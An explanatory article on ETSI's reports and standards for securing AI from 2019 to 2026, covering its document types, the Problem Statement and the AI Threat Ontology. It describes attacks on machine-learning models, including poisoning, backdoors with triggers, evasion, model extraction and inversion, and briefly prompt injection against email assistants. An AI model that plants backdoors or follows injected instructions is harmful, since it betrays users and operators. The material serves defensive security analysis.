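# ETSI's reports and standards on securing artificial intelligence, 2019 to 2026

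## ETSI, the 2019 group and the terms its reports use

The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) writes technical standards for telephones, networks and computing. In October 2019 an ETSI industry specification group (the group) started work on the security of artificial intelligence, which for ETSI covers attacks on AI systems, attacks that use AI, and the use of AI for defence. The group wrote reports that set no requirements. In December 2023 a technical committee (the committee) took over. It revised the reports and issued formal standards, including a European Standard, EN 304 223, in December 2025. How much the change mattered depends on who approves each kind of ETSI document and what the document can require.

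### Members, committees and groups

ETSI is a non-profit association under French law, with headquarters in Sophia Antipolis in the south of France. It is one of three European standards organisations that the EU recognises, alongside CENELEC, which covers electrical engineering, and CEN, which covers most other industries. ETSI is best known for the mobile-phone standard GSM, and it played a leading part in developing GSM's successors up to 5G. It publishes more than 2,500 standards a year, according to *Understanding standards*, ETSI's overview of its documents, and all are free to download. Following a standard is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

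Companies such as BT and Huawei take part in ETSI directly as members, alongside ministries, universities and consultancies, whereas the members of CEN and CENELEC are national standards bodies. At the end of 2024 ETSI had 938 members: 767 full members from 41 European countries, 165 associate members from 23 countries elsewhere, and six observers. Full and associate members vote in the General Assembly, ETSI's highest authority. The European Commission attends as a counsellor, without a vote.

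Technical committees, which answer to ETSI's Board and General Assembly, do most of the drafting. Industry specification groups work alongside them and have much more freedom. According to ETSI's *Standards development and committees*, each group sets its own work programme, has its own voting rules, approves its own documents and can admit organisations from outside ETSI. ETSI offers this format to companies that might otherwise set up a separate industry forum.

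In its Directives, the rulebook for all its bodies, ETSI (2026) requires at least four members to propose an industry specification group. The group can run for at most two years before it needs an extension. Non-members who sign an agreement may contribute but not vote. The group may not take on work that the European Commission has mandated, which is relevant to why a committee replaced the 2019 group in 2023. ETSI (2026) revised the rules on creating, extending and closing such groups this year, so those in force in 2019 may have differed.

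### Four kinds of document

ETSI sorts its documents by content and by who approves them. A document is "informative" if it only explains, and "normative" if it contains provisions that a product or organisation must meet before anyone can claim compliance. Four types are relevant to the work on AI.

| Type | Content | Approved by | Typical use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group Report (GR) | Informative | The industry specification group that wrote it | Background and analysis from such a group |
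| Technical Report (TR) | Informative | The technical committee that wrote it | The default for explanatory material |
| Technical Specification (TS) | Normative | The technical committee that wrote it | Requirements that the market needs quickly |
| European Standard (EN) | Normative | National standards organisations, by vote | European needs that call for national adoption, or a request from the Commission |

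Only the European Standard needs approval from outside the committee that drafts it. For the other three document types, according to ETSI's *Standards making process*, the committee or group approves its own draft and ETSI's secretariat publishes it after an editorial clean-up. Turning a Group Report into a Technical Report is therefore a small change, because the text still contains no requirements and its drafters still approve it. The larger changes are from report to specification, which adds requirements, and from specification to European Standard, which countries vote on and then adopt as their own. A European Standard can also gain legal weight if the Commission requested it in support of a law and then cites it in the EU's Official Journal.

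Under the Directives, drafters working on a young technology are to put their provisions into Technical Specifications until those provisions are "stable", even where a European Standard would otherwise be justified. ETSI keeps the serial number when a specification becomes a European Standard, so EN 304 223 shares its last five digits with the earlier TS 104 223.

### The missing "shall"

The difference in status shows in the verbs. Under ETSI's drafting rules, "shall" marks a requirement that permits no deviation, "should" a recommendation, "may" a permission, and "can" a possibility. For example, if a document states that "the developer shall keep a record of training data", a developer without one cannot claim compliance. If the verb is "should", the developer is free to do something else. If it is "can", the sentence means only that keeping a record is possible.

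Every ETSI document has a short clause near the front that lists the verbs its drafters use in this strict sense. In *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Threat Ontology* (2022), one of the group's reports, the list is "should", "should not", "may", "need not", "will", "will not", "can" and "cannot", with no "shall". The same clause in an ETSI specification for exchanging data between systems, *Modal verbs terminology*, begins with "shall" and "shall not" but is otherwise identical. Both clauses ban "must", except in quotations. ETSI also warns drafters of reports not to get around the rule with phrases such as "has to" and "required to".

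A Group Report can make recommendations, since it may use "should", but it cannot impose requirements. Standards often adopt requirements from other documents by citing them. Because informative documents such as these reports contain no requirements, the drafting rules exclude them from such citations. A later standard could list the group's reports as useful reading, but their advice became binding only if a standard restated it with "shall".

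The ontology's cover also carries a disclaimer that the document "represents the views of those members who participated in this ISG" (industry specification group) and not necessarily those of the entire ETSI membership. The drafting rules require a disclaimer on all Group Reports and Group Specifications, but not on ordinary Technical Reports. This difference has limited significance, because the full membership does not vote on Technical Reports either. A committee does, however, have a regular place in ETSI's technical organisation, which the group lacked.

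### How the group began

On 1 October 2019 ETSI (2019) announced a new industry specification group on Securing Artificial Intelligence. It explained that autonomous machines may make decisions that harm the people who rely on them, either by design or because someone has maliciously interfered. Network security had long followed a cycle of identifying risks, protecting against them, detecting attacks and responding. ETSI thought this cycle needed to be reassessed when an autonomous machine was involved.

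The announcement set three aims:

- **Securing AI from attack**, where AI is a component of a system that needs defending.
- **Mitigating against AI**, where AI is the "problem" or makes a conventional attack stronger.
- **Using AI to enhance security**, where AI is part of the "solution" and improves conventional countermeasures.

Five organisations founded the group: the telephone companies BT and Telefónica, the equipment maker Huawei Technologies, the consultancy Cadzow Communications, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's authority on computer security. They came from telecommunications and its security, and none was known mainly for building AI models. The group's plans reflected this background. For example, the group modelled its Problem Statement on an older ETSI document about the security of network functions that run as software on ordinary servers.

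The group took a few months to settle its work programme. The announcement proposed an AI Threat Ontology to align terminology, a Problem Statement to rank the threats and recommend actions, and a report on the supply chain of training data. The group first met on 23 October, and in December it sent an account of the meeting to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's protocols. The account listed the ontology, the data report and a new item on security testing as agreed, and the Problem Statement as still under discussion (ETSI, 2019).

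After a second meeting in January 2020, ETSI (2020) named five planned outputs, adding a report on mitigation strategies to the four already proposed. The numbers of the finished reports fit this sequence: the ontology is 001, the data report 002, the Problem Statement 004 and the mitigation report 005.

The group also chose its officers at that January meeting. Alex Leadbeater of BT became chair, Kate Reed of the NCSC first vice chair, and Tieyan Li of Huawei second vice chair. All three came from founding members of the group.

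The October announcement called both the ontology and the Problem Statement a "specification", and in January ETSI still described the group's task as developing "technical specifications". An industry specification group can publish Group Specifications, which contain requirements, but the group published both documents as Group Reports, along with those on data and mitigation. The group may have judged the subject too unsettled for requirements. ETSI had said at the launch that there was no common understanding of what an attack on AI is.

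### Attacks on a face-recognition login

A few terms cover most of what the group wrote about, and one example can illustrate all of them. A bank lets customers open its app by looking into the phone's camera. A machine-learning model, a program that gets its behaviour from examples rather than hand-written rules, processes the camera's images.

In **training**, the bank's engineers feed the model photographs of customers and other faces from an outside supplier. An algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until pictures of a customer score high for that customer's account and pictures of anyone else score low. **Inference** is using the trained model. Someone names an account, the phone sends a picture, and the model returns a score between 0 and 1. If the score is above a threshold, say 0.9, the account opens.

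Security engineers usually describe harm in terms of three properties. **Confidentiality** means that only authorised people can see protected information, which here includes the customers' photographs and the model's parameters. **Integrity** means that nobody has tampered with the data or the system and that its results can be trusted, which here includes not letting a stranger into an account. **Availability** means that the service works when its rightful users need it. Strengthening one property can weaken another. If the bank raises the threshold to 0.95, fewer strangers get in, but more customers with a new beard or bad lighting are locked out. In its ontology, ETSI sorts attackers' goals by the same three properties.

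In an **evasion** attack, the attacker crafts an input that makes the model give a wrong output at inference, without changing the model itself. For example, a thief might wear spectacle frames printed with a pattern designed in advance to make a face recognition system score the thief's face above 0.9 for a victim's account, though a human guard would see a stranger in odd glasses.

In **data poisoning**, which happens earlier, the attacker alters training data so that the resulting model misbehaves. Someone at the outside supplier could label pictures of different people as the same person, which would make the model worse at telling faces apart. Look-alikes might then get in, or real customers might be rejected. If the bank keeps retraining on new login pictures after launch, an attacker can poison the model by supplying some of those too. In its December 2019 account, ETSI already included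 feedback from other systems and from people among the data that can change what an AI system does.

A **backdoor** is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Suppose the model accepts any face for any account if there is a small yellow sticker on the left cheek. The bank's tests would probably never find this, because no test photograph has the sticker and the model works normally without it. An attacker can plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data or by tampering with the model directly, for example before the bank downloads it from somebody else.

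In **model extraction**, the attacker queries a model in order to copy it. Here, the attacker sends the login service thousands of faces, records the scores, and trains a second model to reproduce them. The bank loses the confidentiality of a model it paid to build. The copy may also help the thief with the spectacle frames, who can test patterns on it without causing failed logins that the bank would see.

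**Model inversion** also uses queries, but to recover information about the training data. An attacker starts with a blurred face, changes it slightly, keeps each change that raises the score for one customer's account, and repeats. The result may resemble the customer whose photographs were used in training. This is much easier when the service returns exact scores than when it returns only "accepted" or "refused", although even those answers reveal some information.

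All five attacks belong to the aim of securing AI. Mitigating against AI would cover a fraudster who generates a moving video of a customer's face and feeds it to the app in place of the camera picture. The model then makes no mistake in the narrow sense, since the face in the video looks like the customer's. The bank would be using AI for defence if it trained another model on its login records to detect the long runs of similar queries that extraction and inversion need. The aims sometimes overlap, since AI is both the weapon and the target when someone uses an AI-generated face to attack an AI login.

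## The Problem Statement of 2020

ETSI's group published its first report, *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Problem Statement* (GR SAI 004), in December 2020, fourteen months after the group's launch. The 24-page report covers what AI is, how attackers can harm a machine-learning system at each stage of its life, and what had happened in practice so far. SecurityWorldMarket's *Devising the world's first standards for securing AI*, a trade-press version of ETSI's announcement, describes the group as the first standards initiative dedicated to securing AI.

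### What counts as AI

The group defines AI as a system's ability to handle "representations, both explicit and implicit", and procedures, in order to do tasks "that would be considered intelligent if performed by a human". An explicit representation is something a person wrote down, such as a bank's rule that five failed logins lock an account. The parameters of a face-recognition model are implicit, since no single number in them stands for a nose or a beard. The definition therefore covers both hand-written expert systems and neural networks. It does not require a system to learn or act on its own, so it sets no clear lower limit on how simple an AI system can be. A program that fills in tax returns arguably qualifies, because a person needs intelligence to do the same work.

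It is harder to say what the definition leaves out, because the test depends on what people regard as intelligent. Few people would call telling faces apart intelligent, since infants can do it, but the group clearly meant to include face recognition. The definition also describes an ability rather than a system, so it doesn't help the bank decide whether the phone's camera or the outside supplier of photographs is part of what it has to protect.

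ETSI acknowledges that the definition covers a "broad spectrum of possibilities" and limits the rest of the report to machine learning. This includes learning from labelled, partly labelled or unlabelled examples, and reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. The report counts rule-based systems as AI but does not analyse them.

There is a good security reason for this limit. *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* (2020) explains that developers build machine-learning systems indirectly. They choose an untrained model, training data, an algorithm and a required level of performance, then repeat the training until the model reaches that level. Anyone who can alter the data can therefore change what the system does without touching its code.

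### Eight stages and three properties

The group takes securing AI to mean ensuring confidentiality, integrity and availability throughout a system's life, which it divides into eight stages. It considers only problems specific to machine learning. For example, it does not count the theft of stored photographs as a data acquisition problem, because every database faces the same risk.

| Stage | At risk | Why |
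|---|---|---|
| Data acquisition | Integrity | Attackers can poison the data, and careless collection can degrade it |
| Data curation | Integrity | Labels may be wrong, and cleaning or converting data can distort it |
| Model design | General issues only | The group sees no problem specific to machine learning |
| Software build | General issues only | The group sees no problem specific to machine learning |
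| Training | All three | Attackers can make the model leak data, plant backdoors or poison it |
| Testing | Availability | Inputs that the testers did not try can make the model fail |
| Deployment | All three | Queries can reveal training data, and crafted inputs can cause errors or failures |
| Updates | Integrity, availability | An update can set off an existing backdoor or bring in poisoned parameters |

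The group considers training the most critical stage, because it sets the model's basic behaviour. The least obvious threat at this stage is to confidentiality. Suppose the bank trains its model with software that an attacker wrote. The software adds made-up images to the bank's photographs and gives them labels that encode pieces of the real photographs. The model learns these labels along with the rest. After launch, the attacker submits the made-up images and decodes the private data from the model's answers. An attacker who can see the model's parameters can instead hide the data in bits of those numbers that the model does not use.

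Integrity is at risk in training partly because developers often start from somebody else's model and adjust it with a few examples of their own. This practice, called transfer learning, can pass a backdoor from the old model to the new one. An attacker can also modify the learning algorithm so that the model fails on chosen inputs but still does well on the customer's tests. The threats to availability include "denial of features", which targets algorithms that group unlabelled data and weight each feature by how useful it is. An attacker who knows the weights can reverse them, so that the most useful features no longer count.

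In testing, engineers try the model on data held back from training. They can also search for inputs that make it fail, which the group calls adversarial testing. In formal verification, they try to prove that no such input exists within some range. For example, engineers can sometimes calculate an upper limit on the score that any slightly altered version of a stranger's photograph could get, even though they can't check every version. If the limit is below the bank's threshold of 0.9, none of those versions will open the account.

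After deployment, an attacker with a photograph and access to the model may be able to tell whether the photograph was in the training data, an attack called membership inference. The group also lists model inversion at this stage, but defines it as working back from a model's output to the input that produced it, which need not have been training data. Installing a model on devices the company does not control creates a further risk. Processors with a sealed-off area for sensitive code offer some protection, though they may be too slow for the model.

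The sorting by property is inconsistent. The group counts wrong results as a loss of availability when they come from poisoning in the training stage, but as a loss of integrity when a deployed model returns them. It also files evasion under integrity, yet writes elsewhere that a system under such an attack "simply behaves as it should". The entry for model design is also doubtful, because it is a design decision whether the bank's login returns exact scores, which make model inversion easier.

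### Attack types

The group names four types of attack: poisoning, input attacks (its main term for evasion), backdoors and reverse engineering. It classifies attackers by their knowledge of a system's internal workings (full, partial or none), and leaves a formal threat model to its later ontology.

Poisoning can affect more than the data. In federated learning, several banks could each train a model on their own customers' photographs and then combine the models, so that no photograph leaves its bank. One dishonest participant could corrupt the combined model, which the group calls "algorithm poisoning". In "model poisoning", an attacker replaces the deployed model with another. Because this happens after training, it fits poorly with the group's distinction between poisoning, which needs action only during training, and backdoors, which need a hidden pattern in training and a trigger at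 inference.

The group cites a 2018 study of evasion in which a small change to a traffic sign completely changed how a model read it. Reverse engineering includes model extraction, which researchers from Cornell Tech and two other universities demonstrated in 2016. In 2018 a team at the Max Planck Institute for Informatics inferred information about closed models from sequences of queries.

A separate chapter covers misuse. For example, a company may use personal data for a purpose it didn't state, perhaps unintentionally, or a criminal may use a harmless speech-generation program to fool a voice-based login.

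### Bias, ethics, explainability and hardware

ETSI treats bias as a design challenge that attackers might exploit. Bias can come from selecting data to fit an assumption, from unrepresentative samples, from extreme values, or from a model that is too simple or too complex for its data. ETSI does not count deliberate tendencies as bias, such as designing a self-driving car to err on the side of caution. It also says that bias is not necessarily a security issue and may only mean that a system fails to do its job.

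Ethics takes up about twice as much space as the four attack types. The group discusses privacy, the self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, and the uneven record of medical AI. One system outperformed six expert radiologists at breast cancer screening, while another, in Korea, agreed with medical experts only half the time. The group concedes that ethical concerns do not directly affect confidentiality, integrity or availability, but includes them because they affect whether people trust a system.

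It says much the same about explainability, meaning how well people can understand why a system made a decision. Explainability is necessary in a medical system but not in a book recommender, and it is much harder to achieve with neural networks than with simple decision trees. The group concludes that explainability is "more related to assurance and trust than to security". *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications*, published nine months earlier, however, counts interpretability among the aspects of an AI system's IT security. The yellow sticker example supports that view, because the bank's tests miss the backdoor but engineers who understood what drives the model's scores might find it.

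The Problem Statement covers software and hardware in a few lines. Ordinary software flaws also occur in AI systems and need the usual treatment. Specialised chips bring "an entirely different threat surface", but a full analysis of it was out of scope.

### Six cases, few of them attacks

The group introduces its six cases as "real-world attacks that have been observed on AI systems". That description fits the first two at best.

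Some ad-blockers use a model to recognise advertisements by their appearance instead of by the web page's code. In November 2019 Florian Tramèr and fellow researchers described nine classes of attack on this approach and crafted inputs that fooled models from eight ad-blockers or similar tools. In the malware case, criminals disguise malicious programs to get them past detectors, including machine-learning ones. The group cites a study of defence for this case, in which Stuart Millar and colleagues built a detector for mobile phones that withstood four disguising techniques in a test on almost 70,000 samples, some malicious and some harmless.

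The other four cases concern how attackers use, or might use, AI. Deepfakes, which replace one person's likeness with another's in a picture or video, had already been used for hoaxes and financial fraud, but the group describes no particular incident. In 2016, a team at University College London showed that a program could write any text in a given person's handwriting. A forger could use it, but the group reports none who did. Similarly, in September 2016 researchers published a method for generating realistic speech, which the group points out could help someone get past a voice-based login.

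The last case has no attacker. A Californian start-up released a chatbot in 2016 that imitated characters from a television show, and a year later the chatbot could imitate its own user. The group worries that people may behave less carefully when they cannot tell a machine from a person.

The chapter on bias has a better example of an attack on AI. In 2016 Microsoft launched a chatbot that talked with people on social networks, and within hours internet trolls had manipulated it into posting highly offensive messages. This is closer to the group's subject than the handwriting program or the television chatbot, because outsiders changed the behaviour of a deployed system.

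The evidence is thin partly because of when the group was writing. It wrote that theoretical attacks on AI were plentiful, while practical ones "with sufficient motivation and impact" were less common.

### The plan and the result

In October 2019, ETSI planned for the Problem Statement to rank threats and for its recommendations to set the scope and timetable of the group's later work. ETSI's *SAI Activity Report* also says the Problem Statement will prioritise threats, even though it already describes the document as a Group Report.

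The model for the report was ETSI's *Network Functions Virtualisation (NFV); NFV Security; Problem Statement* (2014), on running firewalls and other network equipment as software. Its contributors included people from BT, Huawei and Telefónica, companies that later helped found the AI group. The contributors left out any problem that the new technology did not change. They considered who might attack whom, such as a customer attacking an operator, or an operator spying on a competitor in the same building. They then went through ten concerns, and for many of them said whether the problem was new and what to do about it.

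Operators often copy a server's software to start more servers. If the copies share a secret key, an attacker who breaks into one has compromised them all, so the document advised a separate key for each. It identified no product or standard for checking the layout of a whole virtual network and called this a possible "genuine gap in the market and in standards coverage". On attacks that tamper with a system's clock, it recommended more research before anyone acted.

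Like the 2014 document, the AI report excludes general security problems, but it shares little else with it. It calls training the most critical stage but ranks nothing else. It describes attackers only by what they know about a model. Its recommendations are few and general, which are to handle updates carefully, test on a wide enough range of inputs, and standardise adversarial testing and formal verification in future. The missing ranking breaks the group's own promise, but the 2014 document did not rank its ten concerns either. The lack of a verdict on each problem is a greater loss, because the earlier drafters' colleagues learned from such verdicts what to work on.

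By December 2020 the Problem Statement also had less work left to guide, because the group had approved three other projects before it. When ETSI (2021) announced the finished report in January, the group's chair described its purpose as a "comprehensive definition of the challenges" and said that work on the ontology, the data report and security testing was running in parallel. The Problem Statement did shape one later document, the group's report on defences, which ETSI (2021) presented in May as a response to threats identified in it and in a survey by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

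### The 2025 edition

The committee replaced the report in January 2025 with ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Problem Statement* (2025), numbered TR 104 221. It is the same length, and most of the text is identical. The committee made these additions:

- **Frequency of attacks.** Practical attacks are now increasingly "being observed", particularly deepfakes and others that use generative AI. This replaces the sentence that called them less common.
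- **Definition.** The committee quotes the definition of an "AI system" in the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI, and keeps the group's own definition alongside it.
- **Lifecycle.** A ninth stage, "Results", comes between deployment and updates.
- **Testing.** A new paragraph notes that the AI Act requires tests of high-risk systems.
- **Hardware.** The spread of specialised AI chips may lead people to use AI where it is unsuitable.
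- **Bias.** Problems like that of the 2016 chatbot are also "wider societal security issues", which technical standards should try to capture.
- **Explainability.** A note distinguishes it from "explicability", a broader term, and traces both words to a common "entomology".

The committee added a statement that the group's definition is consistent with the AI Act's, provided that the tasks can influence physical or virtual surroundings. But the Act covers systems that infer from their input how to produce an output, and the group's definition doesn't require inference. The committee also added a "Results" stage without explaining it or giving it a row in the table of risks, so readers cannot tell which of the three properties is at risk at that stage.

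The committee cut little besides the sentence about rare attacks and the cover disclaimer that the report represented only the views of the group's participants. The table, the four attack types, the chapter on misuse and all six cases remain, with minor corrections. As a result, ETSI now describes practical attacks as increasingly common in one chapter but still introduces the cases by saying that many attacks are "of academic interest only". The words "More recently" still precede the 2018 study of closed models.

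Neither edition mentions language models or prompt injection, although ChatGPT was more than two years old by January 2025. "Generative AI" occurs once, in the new sentence on the frequency of attacks. Both editions use "agents" only for programs that learn by reinforcement, not for AI systems that carry out tasks with tools such as email or a web browser.

In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that a language model will read, such as a web page, and the model follows them. The group's definition of an input attack includes this, since it covers any change to an input that makes a system malfunction, but the group's advice does not address prompt injection. A company whose AI assistant reads incoming email and can send replies would find nothing in either edition about limiting what the assistant may read or do.

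## The AI Threat Ontology of 2022 and its 2025 revision

The Problem Statement named attacks on AI but left a formal model of threats to later work. ETSI's group published one in January 2022, the AI Threat Ontology (GR SAI 001), a 34-page report meant to define what an AI threat is and how it differs from any other threat. In March 2025 the committee published a revised version as a Technical Specification, TS 104 050.

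### From a tree to sentences

The group starts from a taxonomy that ETSI already used, a tree with "threat" at the top and four branches: interception, manipulation, repudiation (denying that one took part in an exchange) and denial of service. Manipulation divides further into masquerade, forgery, unauthorised access, and the corruption and loss of information. Each link in the tree means "is a", so forgery is a manipulation and manipulation is a threat. Many attacks on AI fit into this tree without new branches. ETSI classes data poisoning as a corruption of information and incomplete data as a loss of information.

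The tree cannot easily show how one attack leads to another. A thief may have to intercept a customer's data before posing as that customer, or pose as an employee before corrupting the bank's photographs, but the tree puts interception and masquerade on separate, unlinked branches. It also cannot represent one-way relationships. In the group's example, we expect a pupil to trust a teacher, but not the teacher to trust the pupil.

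In computing, an ontology describes a field in terms of classes, their attributes and the relationships between classes. Ransomware, for example, belongs to the class "threat" and the subclass "denial of service", and has the attribute "file encryption". RDF, a web standard, is a common way to write down relationships. Every RDF statement has a subject, a predicate and an object, as in "threat agent enacts threat". The same relationship can be stated in reverse, as "threat is enacted by threat agent".

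Because all these triples have the same form, a program can combine them. Suppose the bank's analysts record that interception enables masquerade, that masquerade enables data poisoning, and that encryption prevents interception. A program could then infer that encryption closes one route to poisoning, even though no analyst recorded this. The group only gives a few triples as examples and "strongly" recommends rewriting ETSI's existing security methods in this form, but does not rewrite them itself.

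### Seven classes and four places for AI

The group takes its classes from Threat, Vulnerability, Risk Analysis (TVRA), ETSI's general method for scoring security risks. These classes apply to the bank's face-recognition login as follows.

| Class | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Asset | Equipment, people or information that make up the system | The face-recognition model |
| Weakness | A point that an attack could target | The service returns exact scores |
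| Threat | A possible cause of harm, in which an agent acts against an asset | Evasion with patterned spectacles |
| Threat agent | Whoever or whatever carries out the threat | The thief |
| Vulnerability | A weakness that a threat can exploit | Exact scores, once the thief can query the service |
| Countermeasure | An asset that the defender adds to reduce the risk | Returning only "accepted" or "refused" |
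| Incident | The unwanted event that may follow | The thief opens a customer's account |

AI can have four roles among these classes. It can act "in lieu of a (human) threat agent", for instance by designing the spectacles for the thief. It can be an asset, like the login model, or a countermeasure, like a second model that watches the login records for suspicious queries. It can also be "an instance of a specific threat against known weaknesses". The group doesn't explain how this last role differs from that of threat agent. A generated video of a customer's face might be an example, since it is a means of attack that somebody else decides to use.

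According to the group, an AI threat agent differs from an ordinary one mainly in that it can observe the effect of its attack and adapt. The group sensibly adds that no amount of intelligence will help if there is only one way to attack and the defender can block it. This is as close as the report comes to its stated aim. Neither edition lists "AI threat" among its definitions.

### Do, learn, reveal

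The most useful part of the report hardly depends on the ontology. ETSI classifies attacks on a model by whether the attacker wants it to do, learn or reveal the wrong thing.

- **Do.** The attacker controls the input but not the model, and wants a wrong output. This is evasion. Besides the patterned spectacles, an example is a malware author who alters a program until a security product classes it as harmless.
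- **Learn.** The attacker controls the data or the model, and wants the model to fail. Poisoning may make it worse in general, or plant a backdoor. The damage is hard to undo, because removing the effect of malicious data usually means retraining the model on a large amount of reliable data.
- **Reveal.** The attacker wants information about the model or its training data. This covers model extraction, model inversion and finding out whether a particular photograph was in the training set.

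Attackers can combine these aims. An attacker who copies the model to design the spectacles combines "reveal" with "do", and one who plants a backdoor combines "learn" with "do".

The division is easier to apply than the Problem Statement's inconsistent sorting by confidentiality, integrity and availability, because an analyst can classify an attack before deciding which property it violates. The ontology is also clearer about which property is violated. Wrong decisions violate integrity, and if performance gets bad enough, the system has lost availability too.

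Some attacks still don't fit the categories well. The group describes attackers who flood a security analyst with false alarms so that the analyst stops trusting the AI. The target of that attack is the analyst's confidence. Prompt injection is a bigger gap. If an email makes a company's AI assistant forward the whole inbox to a stranger, the attacker controls only the input, as in a "do" attack, but aims to obtain information. "Reveal" does not cover it either, because the inbox is neither the model nor its training data.

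### Scoring the patterned spectacles

TVRA calculates risk as impact multiplied by likelihood, each scored from 1 to 3. Impact is 1 if the possible damage is low, 2 if it is too serious to neglect, and 3 if it threatens a basis of the business.

Analysts estimate the likelihood of an attack in several steps. In the January 2022 edition of the method, published the same month as the ontology, they score five factors and add up the points (ETSI, 2022). A higher total means the attack demands more of the attacker and is therefore more difficult. Some factors carry more weight because their scales run higher. Time can add up to 19 points, while expertise can add at most 8.

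The ontology also uses a face-recognition login as an example, but only to list who is involved, from the software vendor to the company that labels the faces. The scores below are therefore illustrative. They compare a thief who uses conventional tools to design the spectacles with one who uses an AI system to plan the work and write the software.

| Factor | Scale | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
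| Time | 0 (up to a day) to 19 (over six months) | Up to two months: 7 | Up to two weeks: 2 |
| Expertise | 0 (layman) to 8 (multiple experts) | Expert: 6 | Proficient: 3 |
| System knowledge | 0 (public) to 11 (critical) | Restricted: 3 | Restricted: 3 |
| Opportunity | 0 (unlimited access) to 10 (difficult) | Moderate: 4 | Moderate: 4 |
| Equipment | 0 (standard) to 9 (multiple bespoke) | Specialised: 4 | Specialised: 4 |
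| **Total** | | **24** | **16** |

A total of 24 means that the attack requires "high" potential, and a total of 16 means "moderate". The analyst then compares this rating with the threat level, which combines the attacker's motivation and capability. A committed thief with modest resources counts as a moderate threat. For this thief, the attack is "unlikely" without AI (a score of 1) and "possible" with it (a score of 2). If opening one customer's account has an impact of 2, AI raises the risk from 2 to 4. The risk then moves from "minor", where there is no primary need for countermeasures, to "major", where the bank should take some.

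The ontology's summary of the method leaves out the threat level and derives likelihood from the five factors alone. Under that summary, a weakly motivated attacker and a determined one with the same skills and tools would be equally likely to attack.

The categories are also coarse. If AI had saved the thief only four points, the total would have been 20, the attack would still have required high potential, and the risk would have stayed at 2.

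### Does AI leave impact unchanged?

The group claims that attackers' use of AI makes an attack more likely but does not increase its impact, which it calls "immutable irrespective of the mode of attack". This is plausible for a single attack. In one case the group cites, criminals used voice-mimicking software to persuade an energy company employee to transfer $240,000. The company would have lost just as much if a person had imitated the voice equally well.

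The claim is weaker for a campaign of attacks, because under ETSI's own method AI can raise impact as well. TVRA has a sixth factor, intensity, which the ontology omits. Analysts add 1 point to the impact for a moderate number of repeated attacks and 2 for a heavy number, up to a maximum impact of 3. If AI lets the thief produce spectacles for hundreds of customers' accounts, the impact rises from 2 to 3 and the risk from 4 to 6, which ETSI calls critical.

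The problem is clearer with phishing, one of the group's main examples of AI in attacks. A fraudulent email needs little time, skill or equipment, so for almost any interested attacker the likelihood is already 3, the maximum. Even if AI made such emails a hundred times cheaper to produce, that score could not rise, and the effect could appear only as intensity, which counts towards impact.

The group says that AI may "dramatically" increase the scale of attacks and the difficulty of responding in time, and it treats both as reasons for a higher likelihood. But a slow response usually increases the impact of an attack.

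When defenders use AI, according to the group, impact stays the same if the AI does an old job in a new way and rises if the business comes to depend on it. For example, a bank that keeps passwords as a fallback loses less when its face-recognition model breaks than a bank that has abolished passwords.

The current edition of the method, ETSI (2025), keeps the same scales and repeats the claim about impact, but adds two rules for attackers who use AI. Analysts should treat the work of developing training data and applying it to the target as bespoke equipment, which makes the attack look harder. They can also assume very high motivation in a fully automated attack, which makes it look more likely. With bespoke equipment, the thief's total rises from 16 to 19, which is still moderate. If the attack is also fully automated, the threat level becomes "severe", the likelihood 3 and the risk 6.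 The equipment rule suits an attacker who trains a model for the attack, but not one who uses a ready-made AI assistant.

### The equation

The group also offers an equation "for illustrative purposes":

Y = β₀ + β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ + β₃X₃ + … + βₙXₙ + µ, where βₙ ≠ 0

Statisticians use this form to estimate, for example, how the price of a house (Y) depends on its floor area and age (X₁ and X₂). They calculate the coefficients β from measured prices, areas and ages. The error term µ covers everything they left out. In the ontology, Y is the field to be explained, each X is a concept, each β describes how that concept relates to the field, and µ stands for unknown concepts.

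But a concept such as "threat agent" has no numerical value, and the group doesn't propose one. A single coefficient also can't distinguish "enacts" from "is enacted by", although the group preferred an ontology to a tree partly because relationships have a direction. The sum also treats each concept's contribution as independent, but a weakness becomes a vulnerability only when a threat can exploit it. The group never uses the equation again, and removing it would change nothing else in the report.

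### Two requirements

The revised document, ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Threat Ontology and definitions* (2025), is six pages shorter. The committee kept the equation and the claim that impact is immutable, but cut the chapter on risk assessment, including the impact scale, the five factors and the list of four places for AI. Most of this is still in the current TVRA method, which ETSI had published a month earlier with an annex on AI that repeats the four places.

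The committee added definitions of AI, narrow AI, general AI, superintelligent AI, cognition, predicate and reasoning. It also added the TVRA method and ISO/IEC 22989, an international standard on AI vocabulary, as normative references, which are documents that a user needs in order to apply this one. In new notes, the committee explains that poisoned data can make a system biased or lead it to wrong answers that favour the attacker.

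As a Technical Specification the document can use "shall", and it does so in two requirements:

- Analysts shall consider AI in connection with each highlighted term in TVRA's basic statement about threat agents, attacks, weaknesses and vulnerabilities, for both attack and defence.
- Analysts shall model a hostile AI agent as a "specialisation" of the threat agent.

Both come from sentences in the 2022 report. In the first, the committee changed "should" to "shall". The second described an AI agent as an "instance" of a threat agent, and the committee changed the verb and corrected the logic by making the AI agent a specialisation instead. An instance is one member of a class, such as a particular thief, while a specialisation is a narrower class, such as pickpockets. A narrower class can have abilities of its own, and the committee gives AI threat agents the abilities to observe, react and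 learn.

Both requirements apply to people who draw up threat models, and neither obliges a bank to protect anything. Only the requirement on specialisation is easy to check. ETSI advises in its TVRA method that there should be "clear and obvious means" of demonstrating compliance with a requirement, but it is hard to prove that an analyst has "considered" AI.

The revision is also unevenly edited. It still refers readers to clause 5 for risk management, although the committee removed that clause. It lists the revised Problem Statement and Mitigation Strategy Report as informative references, which by definition are not needed to apply the document, yet describes both as "essential for understanding the scope".

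### General AI, "decades away at least"

Both editions exclude general AI. The group writes that AI approaching "independent sentience" is probably "decades away at least", and therefore limits itself to software for "specific, pre-defined reasoning tasks". This confuses whether a machine can feel with whether it can do many kinds of work, and only the second matters much for security.

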